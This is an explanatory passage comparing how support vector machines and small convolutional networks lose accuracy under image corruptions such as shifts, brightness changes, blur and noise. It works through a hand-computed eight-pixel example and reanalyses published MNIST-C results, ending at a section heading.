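# How linear classifiers and small neural networks fail under the same image corruptions

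## What is compared: corruptions, classifiers and measures

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or "dog" and "truck". Engineers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on test images of the same quality as the training images. Real cameras, bad weather and file compression produce worse pictures. A *corruption* is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or a sideways shift, that doesn't change the correct label and wasn't chosen to fool a particular model. Two classifiers with similar clean accuracy can react very differently to the same corruption, and the more complex model does not always do better.

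Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, trained a support vector machine (SVM) and a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using clean images together with copies containing random noise. On clean test digits, the SVM scored 97.9% and the network 99.3%. On brightened digits, the SVM scored 97.7% and the network 75.1%. On digits with pixel values inverted along a vertical stripe down the middle, the network scored 95.6% and the SVM 10.3%, about what guessing among ten digits would yield.

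This SVM is nonlinear in the pixels, so the comparison is between two nonlinear models.

### The classifiers

A linear classifier takes an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = w·x + b

The classifier answers yes if the score is above zero and no otherwise. A common way to classify ten digits is to train ten such classifiers, each separating one digit from the rest, and pick the digit with the highest score. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so each classifier has 784 weights and a bias, which makes 7,850 numbers for the whole model. Raising one pixel's value by 0.1 changes a classifier's score by 0.1 times its weight for that pixel, regardless of the other pixels.

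Many settings of the weights may separate the same training data. The linear SVM chooses the one that leaves the widest empty band, called the margin, between the two classes. The classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the label times the score must be at least 1 for every training image. The margin then has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights give a wider margin. Real classes overlap, so in practice training minimises ½‖w‖² plus a constant C times the total amount by which images violate the requirement. A smaller C strengthens regularisation, which keeps the weights smaller but allows more training errors.

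An SVM with an RBF kernel works from similarities to training images instead of from weights on pixels. Its score is

score = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training images, training sets the coefficients aᵢ, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Tibo and colleagues used γ = 0.05 and C = 5. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two images differ in 20 pixels, black in one and white in the other. Their similarity is exp(−1), or 0.37. With 100 such pixels it is exp(−5), less than 0.01. An image far from every training image thus gets a score close to b no matter what it depicts, whereas a linear score goes on changing in proportion to the pixels.

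Papers titled "SVM versus neural network" often contain no linear classifier, because the standard SVM classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses the RBF kernel by default. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) does use linear SVMs, and compares them with small fully connected networks on MNIST. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses a simpler method, fitting a least-squares linear rule to small colour photographs, each flattened into 3,072 numbers, to tell dogs from trucks. In *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines* (2013), the linear SVM is the last layer of a network, on top of two hidden layers of 512 units each, so it is linear in the outputs of those layers rather than in the original image. Whether a model counts as linear therefore depends on the features it receives as much as on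 its formula.

In a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron, each unit of the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the pixels, then applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. Without the nonlinear function, the network would be a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) describes the perceptron, roughly, as an SVM that learns its kernel during training rather than having it specified in advance. The analogy is loose, but it helps explain why an RBF-kernel SVM belongs closer to the networks than to the linear models.

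A convolutional network assumes that the same local patterns can appear anywhere in an image. Its first layers slide small grids of weights, often 3 × 3, across the picture and apply the same weights at every position, so a stroke produces the same response wherever it lies. Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small block. A response can move within its block without changing the pooled output, so the network is somewhat tolerant of small shifts but not of large ones. The network of Tibo and colleagues has two convolutional layers with ReLU, of 32 and 64 filters, then 2 × 2 max pooling, 128 fully connected units and ten outputs. It is small by current standards but has more than a million weights, over a hundred times as many as the linear classifier.

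### The corruptions

Most experiments on small images use one of two public test sets, MNIST-C or CIFAR-10-C. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to the 10,000 MNIST test digits, each at a single severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built CIFAR-10-C from the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They applied 15 main corruptions, plus four extra ones meant for tuning and validation. Each corruption has five severities, and the public data record, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), contains 10,000 images for each severity.

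Hendrycks and Dietterich group their corruptions by cause, as noise, blur, weather and digital. The cause is not very informative for comparing classifiers. For example, brightness falls under weather and contrast under digital, although both rescale or offset pixel values. Sorting the corruptions by their effect on pixels gives five groups.

| Effect on the pixels | MNIST-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
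| Random noise | shot noise, impulse noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, speckle noise |
| Smoothing and loss of detail | glass blur, motion blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Brightness, contrast, colour | brightness, fog | brightness, contrast, fog, saturation |
| Geometric moves | shear, scale, rotate, translate | elastic transformation |
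| Added or removed marks | stripe, spatter, dotted line, zigzag, Canny edges | snow, frost, spatter |

Some placements are debatable. Fog adds an uneven pattern of haze as well as reducing contrast, and Canny edges replaces each pen stroke with its outline. Published groupings also differ. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) classes spatter as noise, while *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) groups it with occlusions and overlays. An average for "noise" may therefore cover different images in different papers.

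The table also shows that the two sets cover different corruptions, which affects any comparison between them. CIFAR-10-C contains no plain shift, rotation or change of scale, so a model could fail on shifted images and still do well on it. MNIST-C has no separate contrast corruption, and its brightness corruption only makes digits brighter.

Even within one group the details count. *ConwayNet* (2026) writes out the per-pixel rules for three kinds of noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a strength parameter c:

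- Gaussian noise adds a random number with mean zero and standard deviation c, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1.
- Shot noise draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean cx, where x is the pixel's value, and divides it by c. Here a *smaller* c means stronger noise.
- Impulse noise turns a pixel black with probability c/2 and white with probability c/2, and otherwise leaves it alone.

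MNIST digits are pale strokes on a black background, and the three types of noise affect black pixels differently. Shot noise leaves them black, because a Poisson count with mean zero is always zero. Impulse noise scatters white dots over the background. Gaussian noise, once clipped, can only brighten a black pixel, by about 0.4c on average while c is small, so it brightens the background overall even though it has mean zero before clipping. For a classifier that sums weighted pixels, Gaussian noise therefore acts partly as a brightness change. Mu and Gilmer's plain convolutional network scored 98.3% under shot noise and 95.2% under impulse noise. The score may be higher under shot noise partly because the background is unchanged, though the strengths of the two corruptions are not directly comparable.

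### How Mu and Gilmer chose the MNIST-C corruptions

Mu and Gilmer started from 31 candidate corruptions. They wanted the final set to reduce accuracy, keep digits readable to people, resemble what could happen to real images and cover a wide range. To choose, they trained convolutional networks on various combinations of the 31 and avoided keeping two corruptions that degraded the networks in much the same way. They also tuned each corruption's severity to a level that "exposes blind spots of modern convolutional networks".

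The plain network scored 99.2% on clean digits and averaged 90.7% over the 15 corruptions. The paper's average of 91.2% includes the clean test set as a sixteenth entry. Most of the drop in accuracy came from translation (56.3%) and Canny edges (67.2%), and the network scored above 91% on every other corruption.

MNIST-C is not a neutral benchmark for comparing convolutional networks with other kinds of model, though this is not a flaw in a benchmark for convolutional networks alone. Mu and Gilmer's results cover six models, four of them convolutional networks, and none is a linear classifier or an SVM. A corruption that severely harms a linear classifier but doesn't affect convolutional networks had little chance of being selected. The 16 rejected candidates include reduced contrast and full inversion of the pixel values, both of which directly change a weighted sum of pixels. The average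 over MNIST-C could therefore make a linear model look more robust than it is by leaving out the corruptions it handles worst.

The tuning can also put the other model at a disadvantage. A severity just strong enough to cause errors in a convolutional network may be far more than an SVM can handle, and each corruption has only one severity, so a milder version can't be tested. For example, the SVM's 10.3% on the stripe corruption shows that it failed, but not whether it would also have failed on a fainter stripe. Scores for individual corruptions are therefore safer evidence than the MNIST-C average, and a score near 10% gives little information about how fragile the model is.

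The "MNIST-C" in *RECAP* (2026) is not Mu and Gilmer's test set of the same name. It applies the 15 main corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to MNIST at five severities each, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. Averages on CIFAR-10-C also need care because papers include different corruptions and severities. *QUTE* (2024) uses all 19 corruptions at all five severities, while *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* uses 15 at three.

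### The measures

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found that the field has no settled formal definition of robustness outside the study of worst-case perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a particular model fail. The review covered only deep networks, and its literature search ran to July 2021. In practice, researchers report one of a few measures.

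The simplest measure is *corrupted accuracy*, the share of corrupted test images that a model classifies correctly. Researchers usually train the model on clean images only, but both models in the opening example also trained on noisy copies.

*Accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy. Where a corruption has several severities, *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a small convolutional network for recognising crop diseases, subtracts the mean corrupted accuracy over all of them. This mean can hide a sharp fall at one severity. Under Gaussian blur, the network's accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth severity and fell to 64% at the fifth, but the average drop was only 9.2 points from a clean accuracy of 99.6%.

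A drop is also meaningless without the starting accuracy. Tibo and colleagues treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties, and they point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. On MNIST, it would have a drop of zero and an accuracy of about 10%. They also prove that a model's corrupted accuracy is at least α − ε − δ, where α is its clean accuracy, ε is an upper bound on the fraction of images whose true label the corruption changes, and δ is the fraction on which the model changes its answer. For their own SVM, with ε = 0 for the stripe, the bound implies that the stripe changed the SVM's answer on at least 87.6% of the test digits.

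*Relative corruption error* divides a model's loss by the loss of a baseline model on the same corruption. In the form Mu and Gilmer use for MNIST-C it is

relative corruption error = (E_f,corrupted − E_f,clean) / (E_b,corrupted − E_b,clean)

where E is the error rate, f the model under test and b the baseline. For several severities, Hendrycks and Dietterich sum the differences above and below the line before dividing. Their baseline is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They also use a plain *corruption error*, which leaves out the two clean terms, and the choice between the two can reverse a conclusion. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the later network ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7% of AlexNet's, apparently a clear gain. Its average relative corruption error was 105%. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because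 it made fewer mistakes on all images, and it lost slightly more to the corruptions than AlexNet did. *Effective robustness* deals with the same confusion by asking how far a model's accuracy on altered data exceeds what other models of equal clean accuracy would lead one to expect.

Relative corruption error also has a weakness when the two models fail on different corruptions. In the opening example, brightness lowered the SVM's accuracy by 0.2 points and the network's by 24.2, while the stripe lowered the SVM's by 87.6 and the network's by 3.7. With the network as baseline, the SVM's relative errors are about 0.01 and 24, for an average near 12. With the SVM as baseline, the network's are about 121 and 0.04, for an average near 60. Dividing by a tiny loss gives an enormous ratio, so each model looks many times worse than the other when the other is the baseline. The drops in percentage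 points avoid this problem and show that the network lost a quarter of its accuracy on brightness, while the SVM lost nearly all of its accuracy on the stripe.

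## A worked example: two classifiers, eight pixels, five corruptions

This constructed example is small enough to trace by hand how a corruption passes through a classifier. It has two images, each a strip of eight pixels, x₁ to x₈, where 0 is black and 1 is fully lit. Image A has pixels 3 and 4 lit, which are adjacent, and image B has pixels 3 and 5 lit, with a one-pixel gap between them.

The linear SVM for these two images has the score

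score = x₄ − x₅

and answers A when the score is positive. The images differ only at pixels 4 and 5, so the widest margin comes from putting all the weight there. A scores +1 and B scores −1.

The small network detects adjacent lit pixels. For each of the seven neighbouring pairs it computes

hᵢ = max(0, xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1)

The network applies a ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 to every pair of adjacent pixels, as in a convolutional network. Max pooling over the whole strip keeps the unit's largest output, h, and the network outputs A if that value exceeds 0.5. On A, pixels 3 and 4 give h = 1. On B, no adjacent pair adds up to more than 1, so h is 0.

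Both models classify both clean images correctly, so the example can show why two models with equal clean accuracy may fail on different corruptions. The network's parameters were chosen by hand to keep the arithmetic easy, so the results don't indicate which kind of model does better in practice.

| Corruption | Linear score on A | Linear score on B | Largest h on A | Largest h on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
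| None | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift one pixel right | 0 (tie) | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |
| Add 0.3 to every pixel | 1 | −1 | 1.6 | 0.6 (wrong) |
| Halve every pixel | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
| Three-pixel average | 0.33 | 0.33 (wrong) | 0.33 (wrong) | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | wrong 7.9% of the time | wrong 7.9% of the time | wrong at most 24% of the time | wrong at least 42% of the time |

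In the linear columns, a corruption that changes an image x into x + d changes the score by w·d, the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by its weight. The network has no equally short formula, because the effect of a change depends on which units are above zero and which unit is the largest.

### Shifts

Moving the strip one pixel to the right puts A's lit pixels at 4 and 5, where their contributions to the linear score cancel. B's lit pixels move to 4 and 6. Pixel 4 marked A before the shift, so the SVM now classifies B as A. A shift of one pixel to the left produces the same two scores. After a shift of two pixels to the right, both images score −1 and the SVM classifies both as B. After a shift of three, both score 0 because pixels 4 and 5 are black.

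The network gives the same output for all of these shifts because it applies the same detector to every pair and takes the maximum response, wherever that occurs.

Training the linear classifier on shifted copies would not make it label them all correctly. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier can label every shifted copy correctly only if the sum of the pixels separates the classes. Their shifts wrap around, so a pixel leaving one end comes back at the other. Here A and B both sum to 2, and the classifier must fail even without wrapping. A at pixels 1 and 2, together with A at 3 and 4, lights pixels 1 to 4 once each. B at 1 and 3, together with B at 2 and 4, lights the same pixels. For any weights, the two A scores therefore have the same total as the two B scores, so the A scores cannot both be positive while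 the B scores are both negative.

Real convolutional networks are much less tolerant of shifts than this one. For example, translation lowered the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's plain network more than any other corruption did. Shifts don't affect the toy network because it takes one maximum over the entire strip instead of over small blocks. A typical small network also passes its pooled responses to fully connected units, which have a separate weight for each position, much as a linear classifier does. Singla and colleagues also list padding at the image border and filters that skip positions among the reasons modern convolutional networks are not fully shift-invariant. *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a 2017 review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, also reports that convolutional networks do not cope very well with changes of location and scale, despite a popular belief that convolution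 and pooling handle them.

### Brightening and dimming

Adding 0.3 to every pixel changes a linear score by 0.3 times the sum of the weights. The SVM's weights are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, so its scores do not change. In the network, each pair's sum rises by 0.6. On B, the lit pixel 3 and the dark pixel 4 now add up to 1.6, which gives h = 0.6 and the answer A. Adding any amount above 0.25 produces the same answer.

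The result for the brightened strip depends on whether pixel values are clipped. Its lit pixels are at 1.3, which an ordinary image file cannot store. If values are clipped at 1, the lit pixels stay at 1 and the dark ones rise to 0.3. The best pair on B then gives h = 0.3, and the network is still right. It fails on clipped strips only when more than 0.5 is added.

A fixed threshold can do similar damage in a trained network. One network Mu and Gilmer tested had been trained against worst-case perturbations, and earlier researchers had found that it worked by thresholding pixel values near 0.5. This works well on clean MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1. On brightened digits, the network scored 44.6%, compared with 97.3% for the plain network.

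Halving every pixel halves the linear scores to 0.5 and −0.5, and the linear classifier's answers stay correct. The network now answers B on A, because the adjacent pair adds up to only 1 and the bias of −1 cancels it. Dimming by as little as a quarter is enough to cause this error, because A's largest h is then exactly 0.5 and no longer exceeds the threshold. The network fails because dimming shrinks the pixel values but leaves the bias and the threshold unchanged.

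ReLU and max pooling do not cause the failure, since scaling their input scales their output by the same factor. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, a 2019 paper on removing noise from images, shows that a ReLU network without biases (additive constants) rescales its output when the input is rescaled, just as a linear system does. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of classifiers with and without biases, then multiplied the test images by progressively smaller numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a convolutional network with biases fell from 89.1% accuracy to 67.1% when pixel values dropped to a quarter, and to 24.2% at a tenth. The same network without biases stayed at 89.0% throughout. The loss varies widely between networks. A fully connected network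 with biases, trained on MNIST, lost only about one percentage point at a quarter of the original brightness.

A linear classifier can have the same weakness. The score 2x₄ − 1 also gives +1 on A and −1 on B, but halving the pixels brings A's score to 0, and with any further dimming the classifier labels both as B. The SVM in this example resists dimming because its bias happens to be zero.

Removing the constants from the toy network doesn't make it safe either. One version without constants would output A when the largest sum of an adjacent pair exceeds three quarters of the total brightness, and B otherwise. On clean images, these two values are 2 and 1.5 for A, and 1 and 1.5 for B. Dimming scales both values equally, so the output doesn't change. But adding 0.3 to every pixel raises A's largest pair sum to 2.6 and three quarters of its total to 3.3, so this network misclassifies A as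 B, whereas the original network misclassified B.

Another remedy is to change the weights. If the pixels are at half strength, doubling the two weights in every h restores the original outputs exactly. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) build a method on this idea in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. They keep the final classifier fixed and adjust the layers before it, starting with the earliest, until the features of unlabelled corrupted images have the same distribution as the original features. They expect adjusting the early layers to be enough for many changes in brightness or blur, because the later layers then receive the same inputs as before.

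### Blur

A three-pixel average replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. A becomes 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 at pixels 2 to 5. B becomes 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 at pixels 2 to 6, so its brightest pixel is now pixel 4, which was black. The linear score is 1/3 for both images, and the SVM labels both A. The network's largest h is 1/3 on A and 0 on B, both below the threshold, so it labels both B. Each model is right on one of the two images, so comparing their accuracies alone would not show that they misclassify different images.

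For a linear classifier, blurring the image has the same effect as blurring the weights. This SVM has weights of +1 at pixel 4 and −1 at pixel 5. Averaging each pixel's weight with those of its two neighbours leaves +1/3 at pixel 3, −1/3 at pixel 6 and zero everywhere else. The blurred classifier therefore compares pixels 3 and 6, which are identical in A and B. Blur cancels weights most when they alternate in sign from one pixel to the next, as this SVM's only two nonzero weights do.

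The network's failure is also easier to repair. Lowering the network's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 makes it classify both blurred strips correctly, because its outputs for them still differ. The SVM gives both strips the same score, so no threshold can separate them. It would need new weights, such as ones that compute x₃ − x₆, which is 2/3 for blurred A and 0 for blurred B.

### Noise

Now add to each pixel an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.5, without clipping. The linear score changes by w·n, where n is the list of random numbers. This change is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the clean score is a distance m from the threshold, on the correct side, the chance of an error is

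error = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For the SVM, m = 1 and ‖w‖ = √2, so the error is Φ(−1.414), or 7.9%, on either image. Only the ratio m/‖w‖ counts, which is the image's distance from the decision boundary. Shrinking all the weights and the bias together shrinks m as well and changes nothing, so regularisation reduces noise errors only if it increases that ratio.

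Two pairs that share no pixel, 3–4 and 5–6, give a lower bound on the network's error rate on B. Each contains one lit pixel, so its sum is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. A pair pushes h above 0.5 whenever its noise exceeds 0.5, which happens 24% of the time. The network answers B only if neither pair does this, which has a probability of 0.76², or 58%, so it errs at least 42% of the time. Pairs 2–3 and 4–5 also contain one lit pixel each, and counting all seven pairs brings the error rate on B to nearly 60%. On A, any pair that crosses the threshold produces the right answer, and the error rate is at most 24%.

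The noise has mean zero at the input, but the maximum keeps whichever pair the noise raised most. *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) gives a formula for the average of the larger of two normal variables. For the two separate pairs on B, before the ReLU, that average is 0.40, although each pair alone averages 0. Noise alone therefore brings the network most of the way to its threshold of 0.5.

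Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, study the same effect in binary features. If each of P independent detectors is on with probability α, their maximum is on with probability 1 − (1 − α)^P. With α = 0.24 and P = 2, this gives the 42% above. The formula also implies that noise crosses the threshold more often in larger images. A pair of black pixels crosses it 1.7% of the time, but 200 extra black pixels contain 100 separate pairs, and at least one of them crosses it 82% of the time. The SVM's error would remain 7.9%, since its weights on the extra pixels are zero. Boureau and colleagues conclude that max pooling suits features that are rarely active, and that pooling over every available position is not always best. A smaller pool would let less noise through the toy network but make it less tolerant of shifts.

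Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* that averaging k values instead of taking their maximum leaves no bias and divides the noise variance by k. They also trained ResNet-50 networks on five collections of photographs and tested them on noisy images. Average pooling beat max pooling on all five test sets, with margins ranging from 0.7 points on birds to 15.8 points on aircraft.

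In the toy network, this replacement would not help. The proof assumes the noise still has mean zero when it reaches the pool, but here the ReLU comes first and removes the negative half. Averaging the seven h values gives 1/7, or 0.14, on clean A and 0 on clean B. With the noise added, B averages about 0.17, higher than clean A.

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, found this pile-up in trained networks on a task much like the eight-pixel one. Their images had two lit pixels on an empty background, and the label depended on whether the pixels were closer together than a set distance. During training, the filters in most layers became nearly uniform, so the layers acted as averaging pools even though the researchers had not built any in. In networks whose filters moved one pixel at a time, sensitivity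 to small displacements fell with the square of the width over which a single lit pixel had spread by a given layer, while sensitivity to noise grew in proportion to that width. They attribute the growth in noise sensitivity to ReLU, which leaves only positive noise on the black background, so later layers add it up instead of cancelling it. They calculate that, in networks whose filters do not overlap, noise sensitivity would stay constant without the ReLU. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with lower test error also tended to be less sensitive to small deformations and more sensitive to noise. Ordinary training can therefore produce both tolerance to shifts and sensitivity to noise.

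*Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) reports that both mean and max pooling reduced the impact of independent noise added within the convolutional layer. This partly conflicts with the toy network's result, but the two findings may be compatible. The larger of two equally noisy values has a higher mean than either one, but only about 68% of the variance. Max pooling can therefore reduce random variation while consistently shifting the output upward, and the toy network fails because of that shift.

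The toy network probably exaggerates how much neural networks differ from linear models. B lies 0.35 from the network's decision boundary, half its distance from the SVM's. For a single flat boundary at 0.35, the formula gives an error rate of 24%. The actual rate is more than twice that because four pairs of pixels each supply a boundary at the same distance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, checked the flat-boundary formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. Most images fell close to the formula's prediction, so at that noise level those networks behaved more like the SVM than the toy network.

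### Changes that alter the ranking

Small changes to either model can reverse these results. Pixels 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 are black in both images, so their weights have no effect on clean scores. If each of them has a weight of 1, the linear classifier still scores +1 on A and −1 on B. But the weights now sum to 5, so adding 0.3 to every pixel raises each score by 1.5, and B is misclassified as A. The weight vector also grows in length from √2 to √7, which raises the noise error from 7.9% to 22%. An SVM avoids these weights because it keeps the weight vector as short as the margin allows, but selecting a classifier by clean accuracy alone would not rule them out.

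Even a maximum-margin classifier can depend on overall brightness if brightness separates the classes in the training data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example. One class contains square images with a vertical line, and the other contains square images with a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. Among linear classifiers that make no errors, the one farthest from the images on average gives every pixel the same weight, so it detects the brightness difference and ignores the direction of the line. On a 5 × 5 image with a = 0.02, darkening every pixel by 0.02 brings a vertical-line image to the threshold. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pixels together, can respond to the direction of the line and withstands much larger changes.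 The linear model's weakness here is brightness, unlike in the eight-pixel example.

Larger filters reduce noise by averaging it. Suppose 16 sensor pixels, each with independent noise, record each position on the strip. A network that averages the 16 before adding neighbouring positions cuts the noise standard deviation per position from 0.5 to 0.125. Its error falls below 1% on both images, compared with 7.9% for a linear classifier that reads one sensor pixel per position. But a linear SVM trained on the larger strips would spread its weights evenly over the 16 pixels and make almost no errors. Averaging therefore changes the models' ranking only if just one of them does it.

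Kim and colleagues prove a general version for filters that smooth the image, in which the noise energy passing through a k × k filter falls at least as fast as 1/k², up to a constant. Consistent with this, larger first-layer filters raised accuracy on noisy images in their controlled experiments with ResNet-50. Their evidence from vision transformers, networks that first cut an image into square patches, is less clear. They rank many pretrained models before and after adding noise, and models with larger patches gain more places. In one family of otherwise similar models, however, the loss of accuracy grew with patch size, from 12.3 points for 8-pixel patches to 15.4 for 32-pixel ones. The models with larger patches also started from lower clean accuracy, so they had more places to gain.

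Input normalisation can change the toy ranking the most. It shifts and rescales each strip's values before they enter the network, so that their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.433, as in the clean images. Adding 0.3 to every pixel or halving every pixel then has no effect, because normalisation undoes both. It also widens the range of values in the blurred strips, so the largest h is 0.81 on A and 0.48 on B, and the network classifies both correctly, though B only narrowly. The network then handles the shift, both brightness changes and the blur, while the SVM still fails on the shift and the blur. Noise remains a problem, since normalisation rescales the noise along with the lit pixels.

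Many image classifiers instead subtract and divide by the same numbers for every image, which does not undo a change in brightness. For the SVM here, dividing all pixels by a fixed number does not affect noise errors, because it scales signal and noise equally. In a deep network, the divisor can matter. Kim and colleagues show that a smaller divisor raises the upper limit on how far a given pixel change can move the output, if the rest of the network stays the same. They fine-tuned a large pretrained network on pet photographs with two sets of constants. Dividing by 0.5 instead of about 0.27 raised accuracy on noisy test images from 76.3% to 87.2%, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

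## A support vector machine and a convolutional network on corrupted digits

The eight-pixel strip had one image per class and a network with hand-picked parameters. The closest experiment on real digits is by Tibo and colleagues, and is the source of the opening example of brightened and striped digits. They tested an SVM and a small convolutional network on all 15 MNIST-C corruptions. The SVM has an RBF kernel, so it cannot stand in for a linear classifier, but like a linear classifier on raw pixels, it compares images pixel by pixel at fixed positions.

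A corrupted digit can defeat such a model in two ways. The whole image may be unlike anything in the training set, or it may look like an ordinary digit whose strokes lie in the wrong place. The results allow a rough separation of the two, because Tibo and colleagues tested each model in three versions:

- The plain version trained on clean digits only.
- The noise-trained version also saw copies of the digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every pixel.
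- The autoencoder version kept the classifier trained on clean digits but redrew each test image before classifying it.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it in a narrow middle layer. Here an encoder turns the 784 pixels into 128 numbers, and a decoder produces a new 28 × 28 image from them. Tibo and colleagues trained one autoencoder on only clean digits, and others on clean digits and unlabelled corrupted ones.

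The convolutional network was trained for 50 passes through the data from each of five random starting points, with a tenth of the examples held back to pick the best version. For the SVM, the paper reports a single setting of γ and C.

### The averages

The plain SVM scored 98.4% on clean digits and the plain network 99.1%. Tibo and colleagues report average accuracies over the corruptions of 69.7% for the SVM and 86.3% for the network. Both averages are slightly too high, because they appear to include the clean test set. The network's scores on the 15 corruptions average 85.5%, and adding its clean score as a sixteenth gives the reported 86.3%. Including the clean score also reproduces two other averages in the paper, one of them for the SVM.

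The plain SVM's average is harder to check because its column in the detailed results shows 69.7 in every row, even the one for clean digits, which is evidently the average repeated. If that average also covers 16 entries, the SVM's mean over the 15 corruptions is (16 × 69.7 − 98.4)/15, or 67.8%. The gap then grows from 0.7 points on clean digits to nearly 18 points on corrupted ones. The results don't show which corruptions caused the plain SVM's loss, so only the other two versions can be compared corruption by corruption.

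| Corruption | SVM, noise-trained | Network, noise-trained | SVM, clean autoencoder | Network, clean autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 10.3 | 95.6 | 22.4 | 33.3 |
| Impulse noise | 25.4 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Canny edges | 34.4 | 79.9 | 60.4 | 81.5 |
| Scale | 51.1 | 94.3 | 64.1 | 91.5 |
| Translate | 21.6 | 51.8 | 23.5 | 52.5 |
| Motion blur | 85.8 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Zigzag | 80.8 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
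| Fog | 58.8 | 64.6 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Rotate | 86.9 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Shear | 93.8 | 98.0 | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| Spatter | 96.7 | 98.4 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Dotted line | 97.0 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Shot noise | 97.1 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Glass blur | 93.8 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Brightness | 97.7 | 75.1 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| Mean of the 15 | 68.7 | 87.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 |

### Training with added noise

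Noise training raised the SVM's average by only about one point and the network's by a little over two. Among the noise-trained models, the network leads by 19 points on average, and the top five rows of the table account for 95% of that lead. The two models are within six points of each other on seven of the 15 corruptions. The SVM leads on brightness by 23 points and on glass blur by one.

The network's accuracy on individual corruptions appears to change much more in the published figures. On the stripe, it rose from 33.8% in the plain version to 95.6%, but it fell from 98.8% to 75.1% on brightness and from 93.9% to 64.6% on fog.

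The gain on the stripe is doubtful, because the scores in the network's plain column may not belong to the plain network. They match the network's scores behind the clean autoencoder to within half a point on every corruption and on clean digits, and in several rows the standard deviations are also the same. An autoencoder that compresses each image into 128 numbers and raises the SVM's average by 12 points would probably change the network's scores more than that, so one column may be a copy of the other. If the plain column contains autoencoder scores, the 33.8% reflects the autoencoder's failure to reconstruct striped digits, which would also explain the SVM's 22.4% there. Tibo and colleagues say they could not reproduce the published average for the same network, and the stripe accounts for most of the shortfall. Mu and Gilmer report 91.5% on the stripe, so noise training may have added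 only a few points there.

The losses on brightness and fog look more reliable. Mu and Gilmer's network, trained on clean digits, scored above 91% on both, so the comparison does not depend on the doubtful column. Tibo and colleagues do not explain the losses. Training with faint noise may make the network insensitive to faint grey in the background, which would stop working once the entire background became brighter than that. The pixel-thresholding network that Mu and Gilmer tested also did badly on brightened digits.

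After noise training, the SVM scored 97.1% on shot noise but 25.4% on impulse noise, so the training did not prepare it for noise in general. The difference would make sense if the RBF kernel's response depends on how far a corruption moves an image in input space, whatever the corruption looks like.

### Far from every training image

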